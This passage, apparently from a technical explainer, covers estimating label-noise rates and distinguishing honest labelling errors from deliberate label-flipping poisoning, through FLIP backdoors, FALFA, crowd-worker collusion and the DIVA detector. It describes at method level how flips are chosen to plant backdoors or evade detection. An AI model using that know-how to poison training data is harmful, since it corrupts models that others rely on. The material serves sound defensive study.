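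In Northcutt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with 20% artificial noise, the method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong, so it flagged about 25% of the dataset. Calibration can only raise that number, so the estimated noise rate must have been at least five points too high. At 40% noise, the same calculation gives between 44% and 47% flagged. They also report an average error of 0.004 in the entries of the calibrated table. That is large compared with the table's 90 entries for wrong labels, which average only about 0.002 at 20% noise.

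A weak model can make the count of wrong labels much less accurate. On Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars, confident learning with a simple linear classifier removed 246,000 of a million training reviews, although the paper cites an estimate that less than 4% of the ratings are wrong. The paper lists almost the same number of removals, 243,000, for a training set half that size, so either the count is very unstable or one of the figures is a misprint. Removing the reviews still raised test accuracy from 86.3% to 89.8% after 20 passes through the data, so cleaning can evidently help a classifier even when most of the removed labels were right.

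### A mixture of two kinds of loss

Training loss measures how strongly a prediction conflicts with a label. The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Suppose a network gives the true class of every image a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among nine other classes. Correct labels then have a loss of 0.11, and wrong labels have a loss of 4.5.

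The timing matters, since the losses of wrong labels also fall once the network memorises them. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise individual examples later. The estimator therefore uses losses from early in training:

1. Train the network for a few passes and compute the loss of every training example.
2. Assume that the losses come from two bell-shaped distributions, and guess the centre, width and share of each.
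3. Calculate the probability that each example belongs to the distribution with the higher losses.
4. Use these probabilities as weights to update the centres, widths and shares, and repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

The estimated noise rate is the final share of the high-loss distribution. This estimate is correct only if wrong labels have high losses and correct labels have low ones.

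The method can fail on the first bank's files, where the annotators mislabel 40% of the 125 borderline files and make no other errors. An ideal model gives the true class of a borderline file a probability of 0.6, so its loss is 0.51 if the label is right and 0.92 if it is wrong. The clear files all have losses near zero. The mixture will probably separate the borderline files from the clear ones, and so estimate 12.5% noise when only 5% of the labels are wrong.

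Rare classes cause a similar error, because the network learns them late and the losses on their correct labels stay high for longer. The procedure also fits two distributions whether or not the data contains two. If a clean dataset has many easy examples and a long tail of hard ones, the tail may be counted as label noise.

### Why three neighbours reveal more than two

*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) compares recorded labels with each other, so the method doesn't need a classifier's predictions. It assumes that each example has the same true class as its two nearest neighbours, which the paper calls clusterability. It also assumes that the noise is class-conditional and that labels flip independently. The recorded labels of an example and its two neighbours are then like three separate attempts to label the same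 applicant.

Suppose a share p of applicants are good risks, the bank mislabels a share a of them, and it mislabels a share b of the bad risks. The chances of seeing one, two or three "good" labels in a row are:

- one label: p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b
- two labels: p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)b²
- three labels: p(1 − a)³ + (1 − p)b³

Single labels and pairs give only two independent equations for the three unknowns. The chance that a pair is "good" and then "bad" follows from the first two lines, so it adds nothing. The third line supplies the missing equation. At the second bank, 60% of single labels are "good" and 45% of pairs are both "good", but several explanations fit those figures:

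| Good risks among applicants | Good risks mislabelled | Bad risks mislabelled | Noise rate | Pairs both "good" | Triples all "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0% | 37.5% | 24% | 45% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 45% | 37.8% |
| 64% | 17.5% | 20% | 18.4% | 45% | 36.2% |
| 80% | 25% | 0% | 20% | 45% | 33.8% |

In this example, pairs alone limit the noise rate to between about 18% and 24%. They do much less to narrow down which class the errors come from, since the bank could be mislabelling anything from none to a quarter of its good risks. If all three labels are "good" in 37.8% of triples, only the second row fits. The same figures would fit with the class names swapped, so the method still requires T to be diagonally dominant. Zhu and colleagues prove that triples are enough to determine a diagonally dominant T for any number of classes, if the assumptions about neighbours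 are true and no row of T is a linear combination of the others.

In practice, the method uses the features that a neural network computes for each image to find the image's two nearest neighbours, then counts how often each combination of the three labels occurs. It then searches for the T and class sizes that best reproduce these counts. Because it uses the whole dataset, its sampling error is much smaller than that of anchor-point methods, which depend on a few examples.

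However, clusterability is a stricter requirement than anchor points, because nearly all neighbours must share a true class. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. With a network trained on clean labels, 99.99% of triples shared a true class. The figure fell to about 88% when the training labels contained 20% instance-dependent noise, and to about 79% at 40% noise. If 12% of triples contained a mix of true classes, the estimated noise rate would be roughly 4% for two balanced classes, even with no wrong labels. The networks had also memorised their training labels, which can hide some of the noise, as it can with N3.

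They also paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, one worker per image. The estimate of T for these labels was off by 0.097. If this is the measure used in their other experiments (the absolute errors summed across each row of T, then averaged over the rows), the estimated noise rate was off by at most about five percentage points. An extension estimates a separate matrix for each neighbourhood of 250 images, which suits errors that vary across the dataset. Its average error was slightly higher, at 0.110.

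### Checking a random sample by hand

The bank can avoid most of these assumptions by checking the labels of some randomly chosen files against the original records. If it finds 20 errors in 400 files, the estimated noise rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. For a large dataset, the width of this interval depends on how many files the bank checks and hardly at all on how many the dataset contains. Halving the width requires checking about four times as many files.

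The sample has to come from the whole dataset. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how confident learning can flag labels for human reviewers to check. This finds errors with less reviewing, but the number of confirmed errors is only a lower limit, because nobody checks the unflagged labels. If 20% of labels are wrong and the method flags 88% of the errors, perfect reviewers would confirm errors in 17.6% of the dataset. Checking a random sample of the unflagged labels would allow an estimate of the missing 2.4%.

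Some items have no single correct label. Northcutt and colleagues had people check 500 ImageNet training images that confident learning had flagged. In 58% of cases, they found a wrong label, more than one object in the picture, or a problem with the categories. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "tub" and "bathtub", and two classes called "maillot". The 58% therefore does not measure how many labels were plainly wrong. An auditor should count ambiguous items separately and report a range. If 20 of 400 labels are wrong and another 12 are debatable, the noise rate is between 5% and 8%, before allowing for sampling error.

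Auditors make mistakes too. If they catch a share s of the wrong labels and wrongly reject a share f of the correct ones, the error rate they report is ηs + (1 − η)f. Solving for η gives

η = (reported rate − f)/(s − f)

With a reported rate of 5%, s = 90% and f = 2%, the true noise rate is about 3.4%. If f were 5%, the same reported rate would be consistent with no wrong labels. False rejections matter most when noise is low, because more of the labels are correct and can be wrongly rejected. The bank can measure s and f by mixing in files whose correct labels it knows, some of them deliberately mislabelled. Auditors should work without seeing the recorded label, since they may be inclined to agree with it.

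A small random audit can miss a rare but harmful error. Dahme's attack changed 48 labels among about 9,600 traffic recordings. A random check of 400 recordings would include two of the changed labels on average and none about 13% of the time.

### How the estimates compare

The next table shows what each method would estimate for four versions of the first bank's file, assuming ideal models and no sampling error. In the first version, the import script mislabels 5% of files at random, and the classes do not overlap. In the second, the annotators mislabel 5% of files, all of them borderline. In the third, every label is correct, but half the applicants belong to a group in which 10% are bad risks and half to a group in which 10% are good risks, and nothing in the files identifies the exceptions. In the fourth, the loan applicant flips 50 labels, and the affected files form a group that a model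 can recognise.

| Method | Import script (5% wrong) | Annotators (5% wrong) | Real exceptions (0% wrong) | Loan applicant (5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest disagreement | 5% | 5% | 10% | about 0% |
| Cross-validation formula | 5% | 3.1% | 10% | about 0% |
| Confident learning | 5% | 0% | 10% | about 0% |
| Loss mixture | 5% | 12.5% | 10% | about 0% |
| Neighbour triples | 5% | 3.1% | 10% | about 0% |
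| Random hand audit | 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Agreement between the automatic methods is weak evidence that they are right. All five give the same wrong answer in the last two columns, because each counts a label as correct if a model can predict it and as noise otherwise. Disagreement is more informative. For instance, if a loss mixture estimates far more noise than confident learning does, that suggests the errors or the difficult cases are concentrated in part of the file.

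Recent comparisons usually report how well a method finds wrong labels, not the noise rate it implies. In *MISF*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added label noise to RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes. They compared confident learning with SimiFeat, which checks labels against those of similar images, and Cola, which gradually expands a set of apparently clean examples. Their own system, MISF, starts from a small set of clean images and adds synthetic ones. The table gives the noise rate each method implies, which is the share of all labels it flagged, calculated from its detection and false-alarm rates.

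| Method | 20% symmetric noise | 40% symmetric noise | 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 61.5% | 78.4% | 67.4% |
| SimiFeat | 42.3% | 63.5% | 44.0% |
| Cola | 20.2% | 39.3% | 24.0% |
| MISF | 25.5% | 42.3% | 42.1% |

Cola estimates the noise rate to within one percentage point at both levels of symmetric noise but misses much of the asymmetric noise. MISF is always within about six points but requires some images with trusted labels. At 20% symmetric noise, confident learning flagged 60% of the wrong labels and 62% of the correct ones, no better than picking labels at random. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Northcutt and colleagues, it flagged only about one correct label in ten. A badly trained model or a programming error could explain the difference, so these figures are weak evidence about the method itself.

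### The right rate from the wrong labels

An estimated noise rate can be accurate even if the method is bad at finding wrong labels, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a method flags 100 of them along with 100 correct labels. It has flagged 200 labels in total, so its estimate of 20% is correct, even though it missed half the errors and half of its flags are false.

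SimiFeat came close to this on RESISC45 with 40% asymmetric noise. It flagged 44.0% of the labels, which is a reasonable estimate of the noise rate. But it caught only 58.5% of the wrong labels and flagged 34.3% of the correct ones. Just over half of the flagged labels were wrong, compared with the 40% expected in a random selection.

The cross-validation formula can give a correct estimate even when errors don't cancel out. With ten classes, 20% symmetric noise and a network that memorises as assumed, predictions conflict with 35.6% of the labels. The formula accounts for the network's own mistakes and gives exactly 20%. If the bank removed every label that conflicted with a prediction, 45% of the removed labels would be correct. The formula corrects the total number of conflicts but doesn't identify which ones are the network's mistakes.

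Better models can reduce such mistakes, but some wrong labels cannot be found from the data alone. If the bank knows from an audit that its annotators mislabel 40% of borderline files, it can expect about 50 wrong labels among 125 such files. Unless something else in those files reveals the true class, the bank will have to check the original records to find out which labels are wrong.

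## What patterns do chosen flips leave that random flips do not?

Finding 50 wrong labels does not tell the bank whether it has a faulty script or an intruder. An attacker who only flips labels leaves no strange-looking inputs behind, as the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. The bank therefore has to look at which examples have wrong labels, who supplied them, and what they do to the model. Five patterns might separate an attack from symmetric noise, but each also has honest causes:

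| Pattern | Symmetric noise | Attack | Honest errors that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in a class | Errors in proportion to class size | Most flips in one true class or towards one label | Two classes that people confuse, or a form with a default |
| Distance from the class boundary | Same distances as the rest of the data | Far away to do damage, or close to escape notice | Script faults (far), difficult cases (close) |
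| Clustering | Errors no closer together than other examples | Flips on a group of similar examples | A bad labelling rule, or a type of image that people misread |
| Shared effect | Flips pull predictions in different directions | Flips push the same predictions the same way | Any systematic confusion |
| Concentration in one annotator, source or period | Errors in proportion to the labels supplied | One account, or several working together | A careless worker, a hard batch, a failed import |

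### A concentration test on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 images in each of ten classes. If 1,500 labels flip symmetrically, about 150 should come from each true class, give or take 12. Each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, such as trucks labelled as deer, should receive about 17 flips, give or take 4.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, introduced FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, counted the flips in two sets of FLIP labels. One set trains a network to classify trucks with a trigger pattern as deer, and the other does the same for dogs and cats.

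| Number of flips, out of 1,500 | Symmetric noise | FLIP, truck to deer | FLIP, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images of the attacked class | 150 | 1,297 | 1,416 |
| With the target class as the new label | 150 | 1,209 | 1,499 |
| Both | 17 | 1,006 to 1,209 | 1,415 or 1,416 |

The last row follows from the other two. For trucks and deer, 1,297 and 1,209 add up to 2,506, which is 1,006 more than the 1,500 flips, so at least 1,006 flips must be in both groups.

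A chi-square test measures how far such counts are from those expected under symmetric noise. For each class, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and sums the results. With ten classes, symmetric noise gives a total of about 9 on average and exceeds 16.9 only one time in 20. In the truck-to-deer labels, the trucks alone contribute (1,297 − 150)²/150, or about 8,770. The other nine classes add at least another 970 because they have only 203 flips in total.

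A small attack is easier to detect when flips are counted for each pair of true class and assigned label, instead of for each class. If an attacker added 50 truck-to-deer flips to 1,500 symmetric ones, the number of mislabelled trucks would rise from about 150 to 200, or four standard deviations. The number of trucks labelled as deer would rise from about 17 to 67, or twelve standard deviations.

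Dey and Islam explain that FLIP ranks images from the whole dataset and can give each one a different wrong label, so the concentration of its flips results from the optimisation rather than from a limit on which images or labels it can choose. Another attack might spread its flips more widely.

### Human errors fail the same test

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowd workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-N, contain real human errors alongside the official labels. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and between 17% and 18% of their labels were wrong. Taking the majority label cut the noise rate to 9%. Choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one raised it to 40%.

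The workers confused trucks and automobiles in about 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than most other pairs. Even in the version with 40% noise, symmetric errors would put only about 223 images in each ordered pair, while a quarter of all trucks is 1,250. That pair alone would add about 4,700 to the chi-square total, which would be about 89 across all 90 pairs if the noise were symmetric. The test therefore rejects symmetric noise for honest workers as firmly as it does for FLIP.

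Errors can also concentrate on one label without an attacker. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images officially labeled "man", but the workers used that label more than 750 times. Some of the extra "man" labels are on images of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labeled "flatfish". Anyone investigating the excess would have to decide whether such labels are wrong.

Some images are also hard for everyone. All three workers agreed on 60.3% of the CIFAR-10 images and were all right on 59.8%, so they gave the same wrong label to about 0.5%, or 240 images. If their errors had been symmetric and independent, they would have done this on only three or four. Confusable classes explain part of the difference, and difficult images probably explain much of the rest.

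It is more useful to compare the flips with errors that people are known to make. At least 20% of the trucks in the FLIP labels are marked as deer, which would stand out because CIFAR-10N workers mostly confused vehicles with other vehicles and animals with other animals. The dog-to-cat attack relabels 28% of the dogs, a rate similar to the honest confusion between trucks and automobiles. Its direction is more suspicious than its rate, because at most one cat became a dog, and people who confuse two classes usually make mistakes both ways. Honest mistakes can still be more common in one direction, though. The workers preferred "automobile" to "truck", and a form that defaults to one answer can push nearly all errors in one direction.

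Statisticians have a formal test for whether two classes have different flip rates. Poyiadzi and Twomey (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, use examples that are equally likely to belong to either class. They call these anchor points, although the term usually means examples whose class is certain. If a bank mislabels a share a of good risks and a share b of bad ones, the chance that such an applicant has a "good" label is

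½(1 − a) + ½b = ½ + (b − a)/2

This equals one half only if a and b are the same. Poyiadzi and Twomey fit a logistic regression and test whether its prediction for these examples differs from one half by more than chance would explain. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) develops the same test with locally fitted models.

For the first bank's entry form, the probability is 59%, so with enough data the test would reject symmetric noise even though the form's errors are not deliberate. If the self-employed applicant relabeled 50 clear bad risks and left the borderline files alone, a model fitted only to applications near the borderline would still predict one half, so the test would miss the attack.

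### The defender sees only suspected flips

Dey and Islam could count the labels FLIP flipped because they had the correct labels. A defender usually has only a list of labels flagged by a detector, which may flag labels in some classes more readily than in others.

Suppose 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels are flipped symmetrically and a detector catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the correct labels in eight classes, but 10% of those in the cat and dog classes, because cats and dogs look alike. It flags about 2,710 labels in total, including 620 "cat" labels, 620 "dog" labels and about 184 of each other label. The chi-square total is about 1,100, even though the noise was symmetric. Many of the flagged examples would also look like cats relabelled as dogs, or the reverse.

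A detector can also hide a real concentration of flips in one class. Dey and Islam applied SPECTRE, a defence that looks for unusual examples within each class, to the dog-to-cat labels. Of the 2,728 most suspicious images across the whole dataset, only 356 (13%) had the label "cat", barely above the 10% expected by chance, although 1,499 of the 1,500 flipped images had that label. They attribute the failure to ranking all the images together, when SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class. A simpler check of each image against its nearest neighbours also produced 2,728 suspects. It caught 67.7% of the flips, so about 1,700 of its suspects had correct labels.

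The defender can measure some of this bias by flipping labels at random in a copy of the dataset and running the same detector on it. If the detector also finds the added flips mostly among cats and dogs, it is probably causing the pattern. Checking a random sample by hand avoids this bias. Among 1,000 random images from the truck-to-deer dataset, an auditor would find about 30 wrong labels, around 26 of them on trucks instead of the three expected from random flips. The sample would have to be much larger to reveal an attack with only a few dozen flips.

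### Distance from the boundary

Suppose the first bank ranks its 1,000 applications from closest to the decision boundary to furthest. The import script's 50 errors should average about the 50th percentile, give or take 4 points. The annotators' errors all fall among the 125 borderline files, so they average about the 6th percentile. If a saboteur relabels the 50 clearest cases, those errors average above the 97th percentile.

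People are more likely to mislabel examples that resemble another class, which *Label Noise Detection under the Noise at Random Model with Ensemble Filters* (Moura, Prudêncio and Cavalcanti, 2021) gives as one situation where noise depends on the input. Wrong labels on obvious cases are therefore suspicious if the bank can rule out a mechanical fault. Flips on obvious cases also did more damage than random ones in Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's experiments.

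But an attacker who wants to escape notice has a reason to stay near the boundary. For each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, Dey and Islam counted the images that could take the other class's label and still match the labels of at least half their nearest neighbours. There were 265 dogs that could pass as cats. The count was zero for 29 of the 90 ordered pairs, including trucks passing as deer. Whether a flip can look like an honest borderline mistake therefore depends heavily on which classes the attacker targets.

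The bank should also measure the distances with a model trained on other data, because a model that has fitted the suspect labels could make a flip far from the decision boundary look like a borderline case.

### A permutation test for clustering

Wrong labels may lie close together even if no single class stands out. If the bank knows which labels are wrong, it can test for this as follows:

1. Link each application to the ten applications most similar to it.
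2. Count the links that lead from one wrong label to another.
3. Keep the links in place, but move the "wrong" marks to randomly chosen applications and count again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times. If r of the shuffled counts are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/1,000.

The 50 wrong labels have 500 outgoing links, about 25 of which should reach another wrong label by chance. The table shows what the bank would count for each cause of error if the borderline files were all neighbours of one another and good and bad risks were never neighbours anywhere else.

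| Cause of the 50 errors | Links between wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Import script | about 25 |
| Entry form | about 81 |
| Annotators | about 200 |
| Self-employed applicant | up to 500 |

Only the script's flips would pass. The form's flips would fail because most of them are on bad risks, who are similar to one another. The bank can allow for this by shuffling the marks only among applications of the same true class, and can allow for the annotators' errors by shuffling the borderline and clear files separately. If the applicant chose his 50 files from the 175 clear bad risks, shuffling within that group would give about 140 links, so his flips would still look clustered.

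Restricting the shuffles rules out only the innocent explanations that someone has thought of. For example, an office might have a rule that marks certain self-employed applicants as good, similar to the automatic rules that Chibane and colleagues studied. This rule would produce the same cluster as the attack.

Wei and colleagues found this kind of clustering in human errors. They divided the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar images and recorded how often each wrong label occurred in each group. These rates varied much more from group to group than they did under artificial noise with the same overall transition matrix (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). The p-value exaggerates the evidence because the test treats ten repetitions on the same images and labels as independent data. Still, the difference was visible in the rates themselves, so honest errors can be clustered even after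 allowing for class.

A list of suspect labels is also an unreliable guide to whether the wrong labels are clustered. A detector based on neighbours, like N3, also flags correct labels next to wrong ones, so its suspects tend to form groups even if the wrong labels are scattered at random. It may miss real clusters because flips in the same region make each other look correct, as Dey and Islam point out.

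### A shared effect on predictions

Flips that are far apart can still affect the model in the same way. An investigator can check for this by computing an influence score, which estimates how much one training example changes a particular prediction. The gradient gives similar information because it determines the direction in which an example or batch moves the network's parameters during training. An attacker's flips should have a common effect, while symmetric flips should mostly change the model in different directions.

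Jha and colleagues compared FLIP, their method for choosing which labels to flip, with relabelling randomly chosen images of the attacked class. Random relabelling needed roughly ten times as many flips to create a working backdoor, and choosing the images that most resembled the trigger was about as weak. Two sets of flips can therefore have the same class counts but very different effects.

They also tracked the gradients of ordinary images with FLIP's labels. At first, these pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradients of correctly labelled images. After about 200 batches, almost one pass through the data, they switched abruptly to the direction produced by images containing the trigger. This match is expected, because FLIP selects its labels to imitate that direction, but it confirms that the flips serve a common purpose.

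Defenders would find this much harder to measure because they do not know the trigger or the target class. They could instead look for a shared effect on ordinary test images. But 10,000 images with nine wrong classes each would require 90,000 comparisons, and a test with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would raise about 90 alarms by chance. The test might also miss the backdoor, which affects only images that carry the trigger.

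Honest mistakes can also share an effect, since every truck that a worker labels as an automobile pushes the model towards calling trucks automobiles. Dahme's 48 truck recordings had a common effect even though he drew them at random from their class. The bank can still use influence scores to find out who benefits from the errors. If 50 wrong labels mainly help one pending application, the bank should check whether that applicant had access to the file.

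### Who supplied the labels

Suppose a clerk handled 10% of the bank's files. Under symmetric noise, about five of the 50 errors should be under his login. If 30 are, he may be dishonest or careless, someone may have stolen his password, or he may have had the hardest files. Errors that all date from one night could come from an intruder or a failed import. Access records may identify the cause when it isn't clear from the labels alone.

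If several people label each file, the bank can separate difficult files from bad annotators. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) distinguishes spammers, who answer at random without effort, from adversaries, who give wrong answers on purpose. A spammer calls good and bad risks "good" equally often because his answers do not depend on the true class. A competent annotator says "good" more often for good risks, and an adversary who reverses every answer says it more often for bad ones.

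Accuracy alone can be misleading. A spammer who says "good" 90% of the time would label about 74% of the first bank's files correctly, because most of its applicants are good risks.

Real annotators do not fit neatly into these groups. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes disagreement over whether spammers act deliberately or just skip the instructions, and notes that genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons. In *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014), Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman use penalties to score workers' reputations, without assuming any particular adversarial strategy. In their later paper, *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017), honest workers, even unreliable ones, follow some probabilistic model, while adversaries need not. Removing outlying workers made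 the combined labels more accurate on real datasets, which is a good reason to remove them but doesn't prove that they meant harm.

Adversaries who work together may give themselves away by agreeing too often. Suppose honest workers label applications with 80% accuracy and make independent mistakes. Two colluders give the same wrong answer on 30% of the files and behave like honest workers on the rest, so each is right 56% of the time. The agreement rates are:

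| Pair of workers | Files on which they agree |
|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 68% |
| An honest worker and a colluder | 54% |
| An honest worker and a careless one with 56% accuracy | 54% |
| Two careless workers with 56% accuracy | 51% |
| Two colluders | 78% |

Judged by agreement with honest workers, a colluder looks exactly like a careless worker. The only sign of collusion is that colluders agree with each other more often than their accuracy would predict if their mistakes were independent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses this idea in an algorithm that computes the agreement rate for every pair of workers and divides the workers into two groups according to whether the rates fit a model of independent mistakes. Identifying the honest group requires assuming either that most workers are honest or that one particular worker is.

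The theory requires more than K² honest workers for K classes, or over 100 for CIFAR-10. In one simulation, with 60 workers and three classes, the algorithm detected nearly all adversaries who answered correctly on the items they didn't attack. When 30% of the workers were adversaries who imitated honest mistakes and corrupted only a small share of the items, the algorithm put all the workers in one group and missed the adversaries. Traganitis and Giannakis also tested it on six real crowdsourcing datasets, but with simulated adversaries.

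Honest workers can also agree too often, as when all three gave the same wrong label to the 240 CIFAR-10 images. The simplest check is to give the disputed items to new, randomly chosen workers who cannot see the earlier answers. If they make the same mistake on an item, it is probably hard. If nearly all of them get it right, the bank should look more closely at the original workers who got it wrong.

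## Can a detector tell a noisy dataset from a poisoned one?

Looking for patterns among wrong labels requires a fairly reliable list of them, which the bank rarely has. Some detectors don't need the list because they classify the dataset as a whole. If a detector flags the dataset as poisoned, the bank can set it aside before training anything. But nearly every large dataset contains some accidental errors, so a detector is of little use if those errors also trigger it.

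### Sorting datasets by their complexity

Researchers first used complexity measures to clean individual labels after an attack. A 2018 method by Chan, He and two colleagues removes an example and its nearest neighbours from the training set, measures the complexity of the remaining data, and uses the result to decide whether the example is suspect. In the earlier file of ten loan applicants, the applicant at 12% is wrongly labelled "bad", and N1, the share of applicants linked to someone with a different label, is 0.50. Removing that applicant and their nearest neighbour lowers N1 to 0.25, while removing the applicant at 45% and their nearest neighbour raises it to 0.63. However, removing the correctly labelled applicant at 10% and their nearest neighbour also lowers N1 to 0.25, because that neighbour is the mislabelled applicant.

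Chan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Causative label flip attack detection with data complexity measures*, examine whole datasets instead of single examples. They describe each dataset by its complexity measures and train a classifier to label it untainted or attacked. They then train the final model with a robust learning method if the classifier detects an attack and with an ordinary one otherwise, because robust methods usually lose some accuracy on clean data.

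They used 70 datasets from two public collections and report that the measures clearly separated untainted datasets from attacked ones. Four names (dermatology, ecoli, hepatitis and page-blocks) appear twice in their list. If they used one copy to help train the detector and the other to help test it, the results would look better than they should.

The choice of classes matters more for the bank. A file damaged by the faulty import script contains errors but was not attacked, and a two-class detector has to assign it to one class or the other. Random flips raise many of the same measures as an attack does. Unless the untainted class includes datasets with accidental errors, the detector will probably learn to recognise wrong labels in general rather than poisoning specifically.

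### How DIVA reaches a verdict

Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, tried to deal with this problem by including random noise in the training of their detector, DIVA. It works in six steps:

1. Collect many datasets with trusted labels, and split each into a training set and a test set.
2. Make several copies of each training set. One stays clean, some receive random flips, and others receive flips from an optimised attack called FALFA, at a range of rates.
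3. Train a classifier on every copy and record its accuracy on the clean test set.
4. Compute 28 numbers for every copy, made up of 22 complexity measures and the standard deviations of some of them.
5. Fit a ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps its coefficients small, to predict the test accuracy from those numbers.
6. For a new dataset, compare the predicted test accuracy with the accuracy the classifier achieves on the dataset's own labels. If the observed accuracy is higher by more than a threshold, declare the dataset poisoned.

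Chang and colleagues call the predicted figure the "clean accuracy". In the training data for the regression, this is a classifier's accuracy on clean test examples, though the classifier itself may have learned from bad labels. A successful attack should therefore lower the prediction and leave the observed accuracy high.

The threshold depends on how much damage the user will tolerate. Chang and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed accuracy by a tolerated percentage. With a tolerance of 5% and an observed accuracy of 90%, the threshold is 4.5 percentage points.

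They also claim to be the first to link complexity measures to poisoning attacks. This is hard to accept because the paper by Chan and colleagues appeared online in July 2020, more than three years before DIVA, and its title names both subjects. Chang and colleagues do not cite it, and they mention the 2018 cleaning method only in a list of attacks. DIVA's more original step is to predict an accuracy instead of sorting datasets into classes.

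### Why an attack can keep training accuracy high

DIVA relies on random and optimised flips affecting accuracy differently. As Chang and colleagues increased the share of random flips, accuracy on the training data and on clean test data fell at a similar rate. Optimised flips lowered test accuracy but barely affected training accuracy, which was about one point lower on average on synthetic datasets with 30% poisoned examples.

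FALFA is designed to produce this result. It starts by flipping labels at random, trains a new classifier on the resulting labels, and compares it with one trained on the original labels. It then chooses a new set of flips, within the same budget, on the examples where the new classifier has moved furthest from the original label towards the other one. It repeats this until the labels stop changing, which took two rounds on average. The new classifier fits the final labels well and the old one fits them badly, much as in the attack by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert.

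On a hard problem, the false labels can even be easier to learn than the true ones. With the original labels of Yeast, a biology dataset, the classifiers averaged 73.5% accuracy on the training data and 65.8% on the test data. The attack raised the training accuracy, but random flips didn't.

The formula for noisy error gives a stronger version of the same contrast. Suppose a classifier for two classes has a true error of e, and the bank measures its observed accuracy on fresh examples whose labels have flipped symmetrically at rate η. The observed accuracy is 1 − η − (1 − 2η)e, while the accuracy on clean labels is 1 − e. Subtracting the second from the first gives

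gap = −η(1 − 2e)

The gap is negative for any classifier better than guessing. With a true error of 5% and 20% noise, the observed accuracy is 77% and the clean accuracy is 95%, so the gap is −18 points. If DIVA predicted test accuracy perfectly, symmetric noise would move a dataset away from the threshold.

This holds only if the classifier has not trained on the labels used to judge it. At 20% symmetric noise, the memorising learner described earlier scores 100% on its training labels but 80% on clean test data. The gap of +20 points looks like a severe attack. Cross-validation would give the same learner an observed accuracy of 68% and a gap of −12 points.

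Chang and colleagues recommend cross-validation, but they also say the observed accuracy is measured on the training data. The choice between the two matters even when no labels are wrong. Their classifiers trained on the clean Australian credit dataset averaged 91.5% accuracy on the training data and 81.9% on the test data. With plain training accuracy and a 5% tolerance, DIVA would flag that dataset and Yeast as poisoned, even if it predicted their test accuracy exactly. The other eight clean datasets would pass.

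### One verdict in numbers

Suppose a classifier trained on clean labels is 90% accurate, and someone then flips 10% of the labels. In Chang and colleagues' tests on ten real datasets, random flips at that rate lowered test accuracy by 1.0 point on average, and FALFA lowered it by 7.6 points. The table applies those losses to the example, assuming that the bank uses cross-validation, DIVA predicts the test accuracy exactly, and FALFA leaves the observed accuracy unchanged.

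| Labels | Observed accuracy | Predicted test accuracy | Gap | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 4.5 | Not poisoned |
| 10% random flips | 81.2% | 89.0% | −7.8 | 4.1 | Not poisoned |
| 10% FALFA flips | 90.0% | 82.4% | 7.6 | 4.5 | Poisoned |

All three verdicts are right, but they depend on exact predictions. If DIVA predicted 86% for the attacked dataset, the gap would shrink to 4 points and the attack would go undetected. If it predicted 85% for the clean one, the bank would investigate an attack that never happened.

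An honest error can also produce a positive gap if the classifier can learn it. Suppose an office has a rule that wrongly marks a recognisable group of 50 self-employed applicants as good risks. If a model classifies the whole group as good and gets 95% of the other 950 applicants right, it agrees with about 95.3% of the recorded labels. Its true accuracy is about 90.3%, so the gap is 5 points, which is above the threshold of 4.8. The numbers would be the same if the loan applicant had flipped those 50 labels. The gap shows that a model can learn the errors from the inputs, which is common in attacks but also happens when people follow a bad rule.

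### Prediction errors on ten real datasets

Chang and colleagues tested DIVA on ten datasets from a public repository, each reduced to two classes and containing 455 to 1,600 training examples. They trained the regression on clean, randomly flipped and FALFA-poisoned copies of nine datasets and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each dataset. The test also included two attacks not used in training: ALFA, the optimised attack by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, and PoisSVM, which adds harmful examples instead of flipping existing labels.

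| Type of corruption | Typical error in predicted accuracy | Average loss of test accuracy at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10 points | 1.0 point |
| FALFA | 12 points | 7.6 points |
| ALFA | 12 points | 7.4 points |
| PoisSVM | 11 points | 3.4 points |

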